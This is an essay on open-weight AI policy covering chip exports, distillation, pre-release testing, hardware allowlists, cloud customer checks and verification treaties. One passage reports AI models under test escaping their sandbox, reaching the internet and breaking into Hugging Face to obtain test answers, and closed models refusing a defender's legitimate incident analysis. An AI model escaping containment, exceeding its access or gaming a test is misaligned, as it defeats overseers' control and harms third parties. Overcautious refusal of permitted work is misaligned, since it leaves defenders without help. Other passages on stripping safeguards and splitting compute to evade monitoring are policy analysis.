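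The November rule limits access to computing power by letting a company that holds large numbers of AI chips rent only about 800 H100s' worth to Chinese customers without a licence. At the speed assumed earlier, 800 H100s would take about a year to train a model with 10²⁵ operations and about ten years to reach 10²⁶. A developer could go faster by renting from several companies, but would still struggle to replace the roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly uses through an agreement with Alibaba.

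The same 800 chips could hold 100 copies of Mistral Large 4 in its 4-bit form. The cap therefore does far more to slow the development of new open models than to stop anyone running existing ones. McGuire also warns that the rule leaves a large gap because it doesn't apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent from data centres in Virginia.

Customisation services are a smaller target, but export law already has a way to deal with them. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they could be aiding a violation if they helped certain foreign customers train controlled weights that were later exported without a licence, and told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. Commerce could ask similar questions of companies that adapt large open models for foreign clients. Those companies have contracts, offices and records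 to inspect, and they can refuse a customer before the work starts.

This would catch people who need outside help, which is most people for the largest models, but not those who can do the work alone, as the Erlangen team did.

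## What are the political arguments for and against restricting copies?

A public dispute over whether governments should use even these limited powers broke out in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and officials in Washington began talking about sanctions. On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few large American suppliers. Two days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter from 25 companies and organisations defending open weights in general.

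### Who wants what, and who would profit

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the final version of that letter, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and address unlawful distillation through targeted laws. OpenAI and Google soon signed. The letter had 77 signatories by 28 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put the total above 270 a day later. Amazon signed late, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that still had not signed.

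Anthropic had answered on 27 July with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants no sales of powerful chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

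Not everyone believes Amodei's denial. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately lobbied for limits on Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position against open-model advocates, days before OpenAI signed the letter. Amodei's denial covers a ban on open models as a category, so a company could ask for narrower limits without contradicting it.

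Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run their own models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms that signed the letter fund start-ups that can't afford the best closed models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Amodei's three measures would favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. OpenAI's position is odder because it signed a letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

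The Trump administration has been divided over open models. Its 2025 AI Action Plan credited them with "geostrategic value", according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, warned that more scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. But Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of theft, and Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. An executive order of 2 June expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of models, and the voluntary testing plan of August excludes both American and Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an open model might still face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

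By November officials were considering a much milder step, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The administration had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Huang resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips. Sacks called Huang's departure a win for Anthropic's allies.

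### Nobody can take back a release

The simplest argument for restriction is that published weights can't be recalled, so a mistake is permanent. Supporters of openness don't dispute this, and the signatories of the July letter accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The best reply from opponents of restrictions is that a release's permanence matters only if the release adds danger. In 2023 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They found limited evidence of added danger. In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecoms policy agency, recommended monitoring the evidence instead of restricting open weights immediately.

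Those conclusions were reasonable for the models of the time, but they don't automatically apply to open models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Since Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, an American company that released a slightly weaker model would add little to what a criminal could already download. The first open model that could help substantially with a biological weapon would add far more risk. People usually cite marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available, in defence of openness, but it is also a good reason to be strict about the few most capable models.

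### Open copies escape monitoring

Amodei argues that open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. A company that runs a closed model can at least look for suspicious accounts, as Anthropic did when it caught the hacking group in 2025.

The letter's signatories reply that closed models fail too, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that many independent researchers will find more problems than one company's staff. They compare this with open-source software, where public review has often improved security.

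The comparison with open-source software is only partly right. When researchers find a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers can fix it, and most users want the fix. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability in Kimi K3 can warn people but can't remove it from their copies.

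Monitoring also has limits. A 2024 article in Just Security described closed providers as able to watch for dangerous use "at least, in theory". Anthropic caught the hacking group only after its attacks had begun. Monitoring therefore seems useful against long campaigns that leave a pattern, but less useful when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

### What rivals and criminals gain

In 2024 the worry was that China would learn from American open models. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rival countries could use open models in military planning and study how American developers built them, which might undercut export controls on chips. Other labs had already built models using the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2.

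By 2026 some American companies were also learning from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, gives the example of Thinking Machines, which trained its Inkling model from scratch but then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for the first stage of fine-tuning. Restricting American releases would now deprive Chinese companies of fairly little.

The argument has therefore shifted to Chinese models. An article in Just Security (2026) argues that the Chinese military's use of these models threatens Americans, and that American firms' adoption of them is displacing American open-model developers. The displacement is a matter of commercial competition. The military use is a serious security concern, but restricting copies wouldn't address it, because the Chinese military doesn't need a public download. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in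 secret and gives only to the army.

If the aim is to hold back a rival state, controls on chips look more promising than restrictions on copies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals, together with an end to licensed H200 sales, would widen America's lead in computing power over China from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be from 5-fold to 17-fold, depending mostly on how many chips China makes.

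Criminals do benefit from public downloads. But Amodei points out that a ban on American companies using Chinese models wouldn't stop them, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers testing models before release, and accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might, out of self-interest, agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

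### Is distillation theft?

Distillation copies a closed model's abilities using only its answers, not its weights. Amodei says it takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones, but not past them.

Kratsios claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 in a covert, industrial-scale operation. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, called the alleged conduct "IP theft and industrial espionage". A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before and credited the company's own architecture. Several researchers also doubted that the timing fit, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out. Anthropic had switched it off for most of June.

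The signatories of the July letter describe distillation as a common technique and want the law to target unlawful cases. Even if Moonshot did what Kratsios alleges, restricting copies of Kimi K3 would be an indirect remedy, because a company can distil a model without publishing the result. Publication increases the loss to the original developer, since any competitor can then benefit for free. But the obvious place to stop distillation is the closed model's own service. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began preventing users from editing their conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

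Distillation also affects how many open models American labs release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear others would distil them.

### How much is a delay worth?

Even temporary restrictions can help. If a government holds back a model for a few weeks, testers can look for dangerous abilities and defenders can fix the weaknesses the model finds.

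Suppose p is the chance that a model is dangerous, q is the chance that the tests detect this, H is the harm avoided by not releasing it, and C is the cost of delaying a release. Testing every model is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

If one model in 100 is dangerous and the tests catch half of those, delaying every model for testing is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do more than 200 times as much harm as a delay. That is plausible for a model that could help start a pandemic, but much less so for one that writes slightly better spam.

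The strongest reply is that other countries won't wait. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will publish an equally dangerous model, the delay prevents only a fifth as much harm, and H has to be more than 1,000 times C to justify the delay. Amodei wants the tests to be global for the same reason.

Tests can pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that if officials set the threshold badly, a dangerous model that passes will spread around the world.

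A delay also helps some defenders more than others. A software company can often fix a flaw in days or weeks. Amodei fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. A 30-day delay would do little against such a threat, so the argument for restricting such a model supports never publishing it.

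### Would restrictions help foreign models?

Opponents of restriction say that limits in one country will just move users to another country's models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that policies impeding American open-weight developers are the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI.

American companies already use many Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool and built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

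It is unclear how much companies use Chinese models. These models have a large share of the traffic on OpenRouter, but that traffic excludes models that companies run privately, so the share may understate their total use. It could also overstate it, because OpenRouter is designed to let customers switch between models, so its users are probably more sensitive to price than most. Airbnb says its AI work runs "overwhelmingly" on American models.

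All this happened without any American restriction on open weights, so it doesn't show what a restriction would do. That would depend on whose models the government restricted. A rule that stopped Meta from publishing would probably send some of its users to Alibaba. A ban on Chinese models might send their users to OpenAI or to a foreign host. The argument is therefore strong against limits on American developers and weaker against limits on Chinese ones.

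Officials could also try to increase the supply of American open models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, says America has to lead on open-source AI. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading labs an exemption from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The institute admits that few models may be both good enough to compete and safe enough to release.

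Some of the claimed security risks of Chinese models are manageable. Uren finds the congressional report "a bit handwavy" about these risks. DoorDash told the investigators that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes and treats all model output as untrusted, which are sensible precautions for a model from any country. The Manhattan Institute reports more specific problems, including that Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones in independent tests.

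### Power in a few hands

If only closed models are legal, a few companies decide what everyone else may do with AI, and a government can pressure all of them at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares the choice to being a free farmer or a corporate serf, because open-weight AI is the only kind users can really own. It also acknowledges that open weights remove any chance of stopping criminals from using the models. The letter's signatories argue that a small number of closed models would be single points of failure. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that governments could interfere with people's access to information.

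Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but he mainly fears an authoritarian government having the strongest AI. Open weights do little to prevent that. They give many people a model that was recently the best, but a government with far more chips can run more copies of it and train a better one.

Open weights seem to spread control over a model more evenly than they spread computing power. When Moonshot publishes a model, a hospital with two GPUs gains the ability to leave a supplier that raises its prices or changes its rules, though it doesn't become a rival to Microsoft. Being able to leave is very valuable even if the hospital never does.

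Mandatory testing could concentrate power by accident. A test that costs $1 million would hardly matter to OpenAI but might stop a university from publishing. The exemption that Amodei welcomes would reduce this problem, provided officials don't lower the threshold later. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Amodei's concerns about cybersecurity credible but thinks restrictions may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

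### Do defenders need open models?

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of this argument, though an unusual one because the attacker was a set of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual refusals turned down. According to ComplexDiscovery, the models used an unknown flaw to escape the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the evidence, leading American closed models refused to process it because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face says it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack.

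This is good evidence that relying only on closed models can leave a defender without a usable model during an attack. It is weaker evidence that everyone should have the most capable open weights. The closed models failed because of their providers' rules, and a provider could fix that by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less. But the provider would have to approve each team before an attack, and small organisations would probably be approved last.

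The open model was useful because it didn't refuse, and it would have been useful to a criminal for the same reason. One incident can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more overall. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more, and wants tests to settle the question. But a test before release can measure only what a model can do. Whether defenders gain more also depends on how quickly they install fixes and how many attackers there are.

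A chip that enforced an allowlist might not have stopped Hugging Face from using a well-known published model, since the authority could have approved it in advance. But if the security team had needed to fine-tune the model during the attack, the chip would have blocked the new version because it would not have been on the list.

### Countries that build on other people's weights

Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, so open weights offer them a cheaper start. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and developers disclose how they build 40 of those. Of the 40, 17 are built from scratch, 19 are built on existing open weights and 4 combine both approaches, so 23 depend at least partly on open weights.

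Rich countries also build on Chinese open-weight models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received money from a Japanese government programme, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

The June order against Anthropic made this route more attractive. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. A Lawfare article treats both as responses to American policy. A model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train, so the order can have affected only the timing and the marketing. The marketing was effective because customers had just seen an American supplier become unavailable. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan's view that much of the world would now, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese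 open-weight models.

Sceptics reply that this replaces dependence on America with dependence on China. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* adds that publishing weights moves the cost of running the models to the countries that use them.

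China might limit the supply. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models that pass certain thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), these include 2 trillion weights for models trained on sensitive data and a place in the world's top ten. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would get streamlined approval, such as automatic licences. Meanwhile, companies must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as a new requirement for a draft of this kind.

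CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open weights may be shifting. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* notes that the government could later narrow or withdraw even an automatic licence. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) had expected something similar in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, with basic models released freely, the best ones subject to security reviews and the most sensitive limited to domestic use.

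Neither China nor the United States can switch off a model that Japan or Brazil has already downloaded. This permanence worries security officials, but it is what countries like Japan and Brazil want. It only protects their access to the models they already have. If Beijing stopped releasing new ones, their copies would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models.

### Privacy and research

Users of a closed model have to send their data to somebody else. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* cites the order to show that a provider's records can end up in court. The Erlangen hospital avoids that risk because its letters never leave the building.

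Researchers also need weights they can inspect and change. A team studying how fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, for example, has to be able to fine-tune the model.

A reasonable reply is that these uses don't require the most capable models to be public, since the hospital and most research can use small ones. Privacy is therefore a strong argument against restricting all open weights, but a weak one against restricting only the few most capable models. That second argument would become stronger if ordinary work began to need models that capable. The Atlantic Council article says new laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory will run models of about 120 billion weights, so private users' models are getting larger too.

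### Objections to putting the restriction in the chip

Some people who would accept a ban on publishing a dangerous model still object to a chip that enforces it, because the chip would sit inside other people's property for years and could enforce other rules later.

One objection to restricting copies is that it would amount to surveillance of private computing. The loss of privacy would come mainly from proving compliance to an outsider, because a chip could check each model against a signed allowlist and refuse those not on it without ever reporting anything. But the enforcing authority would then have no evidence that the check was working. To get it, the authority would need something more intrusive, such as logs of prompts and answers or a monitor on the power supply.

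Supporters can reply that the rule should cover only data-centre chips. This would protect the privacy of people using computers at home, although data centres also process their emails and medical records. It would also exempt the gaming cards that already run small models, making enforcement less complete.

Foreign buyers also fear that another government could turn off their chips. The June order made this easier to imagine. IAPP cites a Politico report that executives were "unnerved" by the order and feared it would undermine US efforts to sell AI technology abroad. A country that responded by running open weights on its own servers would be vulnerable again if those servers needed permission from the US government.

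Sharing control of the signing keys would help, but how much depends on the number of signatures required. If the chips stop when a licence expires, any group large enough to block a new licence can shut them down by refusing to sign. If five governments held keys and four had to sign, any two could shut down everyone's chips. If only two had to sign, it would take four governments to shut the chips down, but any two could approve a model that the other three considered dangerous.

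The designers could instead let chips run until enough parties sign an order to stop. That would reassure a buyer in France or India, since the chips would stay on by default. It would also help a smuggler, who could keep the chips offline so that the order never arrived.

Publishing the chip's design would let outside engineers look for hidden functions, which might address China's complaints about backdoors better than Nvidia's assurances did. Buyers would still need to check that the chips they received matched the published design. That is hard without destroying the chip, so they would have to test samples and trust the rest.

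Even a perfectly secure chip would enforce bad decisions if the companies being regulated gained influence over the authority that approves models. Sacks's warning about regulatory capture is more serious here than for a voluntary testing programme, because a model left off the approved list wouldn't run at all. The authority would need experts in frontier models, and most of them work or have worked for a few companies that would benefit from slow approval of free competitors. Sharing the keys among several holders doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same testers.

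Published criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal would make regulatory capture easier to notice and correct. They would also help independent developers who can't afford to lobby. But some tests for weapons knowledge have to stay secret, because publishing the questions would help people cheat and might reveal dangerous information. A developer who failed one would have to accept the result without seeing all the evidence, or find an independent reviewer whom both sides trusted.

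## Where could a line be drawn that would hold?

A less absolute rule would let some unapproved models run on hardware that nobody checks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a government wants to prevent, which might be large training runs, the mass deployment of a dangerous model, or every dangerous use of one.

The amount of unverified hardware a rule can allow varies widely among these aims. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on only a few. A rule about training therefore doesn't need to cover small groups of chips. Mass deployment, such as thousands of copies attacking companies at once, also takes thousands of chips, and stopping 90% of the copies would prevent most of the harm. But a rule has to stop practically everyone if one person with one copy can do the harm.

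### Regulating only large groups of chips

A size threshold exempts anyone who has fewer than a set number of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the line at the computing power of 16 H100s in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Owners of any larger group of AI chips would have to place them in a declared facility within 120 days, and inspectors would check their use there.

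The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The authority would therefore have to establish that nobody was doing banned training in the declared facilities and that no large group of chips existed elsewhere.

MIRI chose 16 partly to fit these limits. Under its assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower line would also be harder to enforce. MIRI expects authorities to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

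Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds. Two of these would start licensing or monitoring at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. They would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, 1,000 times MIRI's limit.

Even under MIRI's line, unverified hardware could run very large downloaded models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used a public version that stores most of them at 4 bits. That version takes up a little over 500 gigabytes, so eight H100s can hold one copy and 16 can hold two. At 8 bits per weight, the model would fit on 13 H100s. Excluding the 4-bit version would require lowering the line to six H100s, which is below the eight MIRI suggests as a stricter line.

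MIRI accepts this limitation. Its draft treaty says it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, so it restricts only how much further training they can do. The limit is 10²³ operations, which 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach. The Erlangen hospital's 58-hour run would be far below that. If each of its two cards did 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.4% of the amount that needs approval. But removing a model's safeguards, which can take only a few dozen examples, would also stay far below the limit.

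A determined developer might instead split a large training run among many small groups of chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that training methods that need less communication make this easier to do and harder to detect and shut down. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original definition left this loophole. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s.

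MIRI estimates from a simulation that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The cheater would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit all of them without anyone revealing the operation. This is a good reason to think the limit would deter secret frontier training, but it still allows enough memory to hold two copies of Kimi K2.

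Any fixed threshold also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² after about 4.2 years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. At the faster rate, the same drop would take 13 or 14 months.

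Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a new model matches an older one's test scores with less computation, but each reduction would bring more people under the rule. MIRI would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, a ban it admits is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It concedes that tracking researchers and gathering chips into fewer places could help an authoritarian government.

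If inspectors missed 100 H100s, their owner could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months. Wrongly including a small cluster would do less damage, because its owner could move the chips to a monitored data centre and keep using them remotely.

### Making cloud companies check their customers

A few cloud companies own most of the large clusters, so a government could have them do some of the enforcement. Banks must already identify their customers, and Ansari describes a similar duty for computing that would cover a customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. The American order of 2023, since revoked, required identity checks on foreign customers. For billing, cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each customer uses.

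Refusing particular models is harder, and how hard depends on the service. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 for its customers loads the model itself, so it can easily remove it. A company that only rents out chips usually can't see which weights a customer has loaded. It could forbid certain models in its contract and close the account of a customer who ran one, but it would often need a tip to find out.

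Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that protects customers' data better. Cloud companies would count the chip-hours each customer used and issue warnings as the total approached a regulatory threshold. They wouldn't need to inspect the customer's data or code.

This could work for training, but it would miss small-scale use of a finished model. On MIRI's assumptions, 10²⁴ operations take about 281,000 chip-hours. An eight-chip server running Kimi K2 day and night uses about 70,000 chip-hours a year, so it would take about four years to reach that total.

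A customer can also divide the work among several companies, much as criminals "structure" bank deposits by splitting them into amounts too small to report. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Splitting a training run slows it down because the chips have to exchange results, but splitting inference barely slows it, since separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. A customer who wanted 1,000 copies of Kimi K2 could rent 8,000 chips from one company, or 160 from each of 50.

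Cloud companies could catch this only by comparing customer records, and Ansari thinks the main difficulty is getting the companies to coordinate. A shared register would help, but it would also give a government a list of who uses AI and how much. Many customers would object, particularly those that compete with one another or work for a foreign government.

People who own their chips would remain outside the system. Barnett therefore suggests offering small buyers cloud access and limiting their direct purchases of chips. That would make chips easier to track, but it would take away the option the Erlangen hospital chose to protect its patients' letters. A government could exempt hospitals, but it would then have to decide which other small buyers had an equally good reason for an exemption.

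Mistakes are usually easier to correct here than with the other lines. If a company wrongly refuses a customer, the customer can appeal or try a competitor. If it wrongly accepts one, it can close the account later and give investigators its records. Closing the account and sharing records don't help if the customer needed only one answer or has already copied the weights to a private server.

### Testing weights before release

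A testing rule applies before any public copies exist. The developer has to show that the model passed and that the published model is the one the testers examined.

The second point is hard to prove for a closed model. Ammann and Dalrymple observe in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that outsiders can't be confident that a test result belongs to the model it is said to describe, or that nobody has changed the model since. Publishing the weights largely solves this problem. Testers can record a hash of the files they examined, and anyone who downloads the model can check their copy against it. Independent researchers can also repeat the tests.

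People can modify an open-weight model as soon as they have its weights, so testing only the original version isn't enough. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that somebody could modify to cause catastrophic harm, or to help develop another model that would. Testers using this standard should remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it for dangerous tasks before judging it.

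Even then, they can't try every method that someone might invent later. Barnett also notes that some models become more capable when they run for longer. A model could therefore pass a test that uses little computing power but become dangerous with more.

Testing also binds only developers within the government's reach, which is why Anthropic wants it to be global. Britain's tests are voluntary, and Ansari points out that this approach doesn't address how to verify compliance if participation becomes contested.

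Barnett suggests placing resident inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power stations, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would make it harder to publish an untested model, though someone might still steal one before testing finished.

A missed danger is permanent, whereas a false alarm delays a useful model and can be reversed. Suppose developers submit ten dangerous models over several years and the tests have a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten is

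0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

This assumes the tests fail independently. If every tester overlooked the same danger, all the tests might miss it. Catching nine out of ten dangerous models would be worthwhile if each model did limited damage, but not if one release could make a pandemic possible.

### Treaties that tolerate some hidden chips

A treaty could accept that governments will never find every chip, provided the hidden ones are too few to matter. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examine whether states could check one another's compliance. They make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

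- Training spread across many data centres will be almost as efficient as training in one, so small sites need checking too.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The results vary with the type of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
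|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks or sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

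The study found that states could verify many agreements today. Those agreements involve cooperation, and none requires proof of which model a chip is running, so the finding is less encouraging for a rule about open weights than it sounds. Rules about data centres would need new verification hardware at each site and a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without revealing secrets.

Harack and colleagues would use satellite images and intelligence work to detect activity that a state doesn't declare. These methods can reveal the broad shape of another country's investment in chips and power supplies. But the researchers say that one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computations without the other's cooperation. The methods should work much better for finding a secret data centre than a single server.

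How many hidden chips a treaty can tolerate depends on its training limit. If C is the limit, v is the number of useful operations a chip performs each second and T is the time available in seconds, the number of chips needed to reach the limit is

N = C / (v × T)

On MIRI's assumptions, 32 hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year. It would take 320 to reach 10²⁵, the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and 32,000 to reach 10²⁷. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 chips, so a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ looks much easier to verify. But it would also permit far more capable models, some of which developers might publish.

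Smugglers have already taken far more chips into China than any of these limits would allow. Those chips are hidden from American officials, but Chinese officials may know about many of them and could declare them if China joined a treaty. China could also keep some back, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

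The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep mistrust, which Barnett cites as a hopeful precedent. He doubts that today's leaders would accept such inspections for AI, but thinks they might if they feared a catastrophe. Nuclear inspectors also had large objects to count, whereas the 32 chips that might escape a strict treaty would fit in four servers, each able to run a copy of Kimi K2.

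If one government wrongly believed that another was cheating, it might restart its own programme. Missing real cheating could give the cheater a dangerous lead. States would therefore need a way to investigate suspicions before acting on them, and an agreed procedure for inspecting sensitive sites.

### Rewarding people who use verified hardware

A government could leave unverified hardware legal and offer benefits to people who choose verified hardware. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that this could allow wider exports of chips and AI models, because buyers could prove how they were using them without handing over private data. They compare today's AI market to the market for used cars before odometers, when buyers had little reason to trust a seller's claims about a car's condition.

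One proposed design relies on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). An exporter could supply FlexHEG chips together with locked models that run only on such hardware, which would keep the safeguards in place abroad.

Ammann and Dalrymple don't expect companies to develop the technology quickly enough on their own. They propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, which would build a mature prototype and then leave production to industry. Both have promoted FlexHEG in other work, so they aren't neutral about funding it.

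This line demands the least from people who don't want to take part. If the Erlangen hospital's cards couldn't be verified, the hospital would lose access to some restricted models but could keep running its own. An honest buyer whose hardware failed a check would also lose only that access. Accepting a false proof would be worse, because the cheater might then extract and publish the restricted weights.

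Open weights reduce the value of the reward, since a buyer can use a free model that is only months behind the best. If the enclosure for each chip cost $5,000, the highest figure Petrie and colleagues gave for their early prototype, an eight-chip server would cost $40,000 more. A bank might pay that for the best available model, but the hospital's small model already does its job. A criminal would have even less reason to accept monitoring.

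Easier access to chips is a stronger reward because chips, unlike open model weights, can't be downloaded. A company that wants 10,000 of them has few alternatives to the leading suppliers, and Nvidia has already made monitoring a condition of preferred access for some cloud companies. MIRI's draft treaty also uses chip access as an incentive, since countries that joined could buy AI chips and those that refused normally couldn't. Such an incentive begins to resemble a ban, especially for a country with no supplier of its own.

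The main danger is that generous exports would spread chips around the world before anyone knew whether the locks worked. Barnett warns that widespread proliferation may be effectively irreversible. Ammann and Dalrymple's plan would be safer if exporters waited for independent engineers to attack the hardware and publish the results. But exporters would lose sales while they waited, and foreign competitors might sell unverified chips instead.

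### Matching the lines to the aims

The five lines differ most in what they can do after a dangerous model has become public.

| Line | Large training runs | Mass deployment | Any single dangerous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size threshold** | Strong while training needs many chips | Partial, because inspectors must also identify the models running | Very weak |
| **Cloud duties** | Useful if companies share records | Strong for rented chips | Weak |
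| **Testing before release** | Little effect | Strong for models that fail and stay private | Strong only if no dangerous model gets past the tests or leaks |
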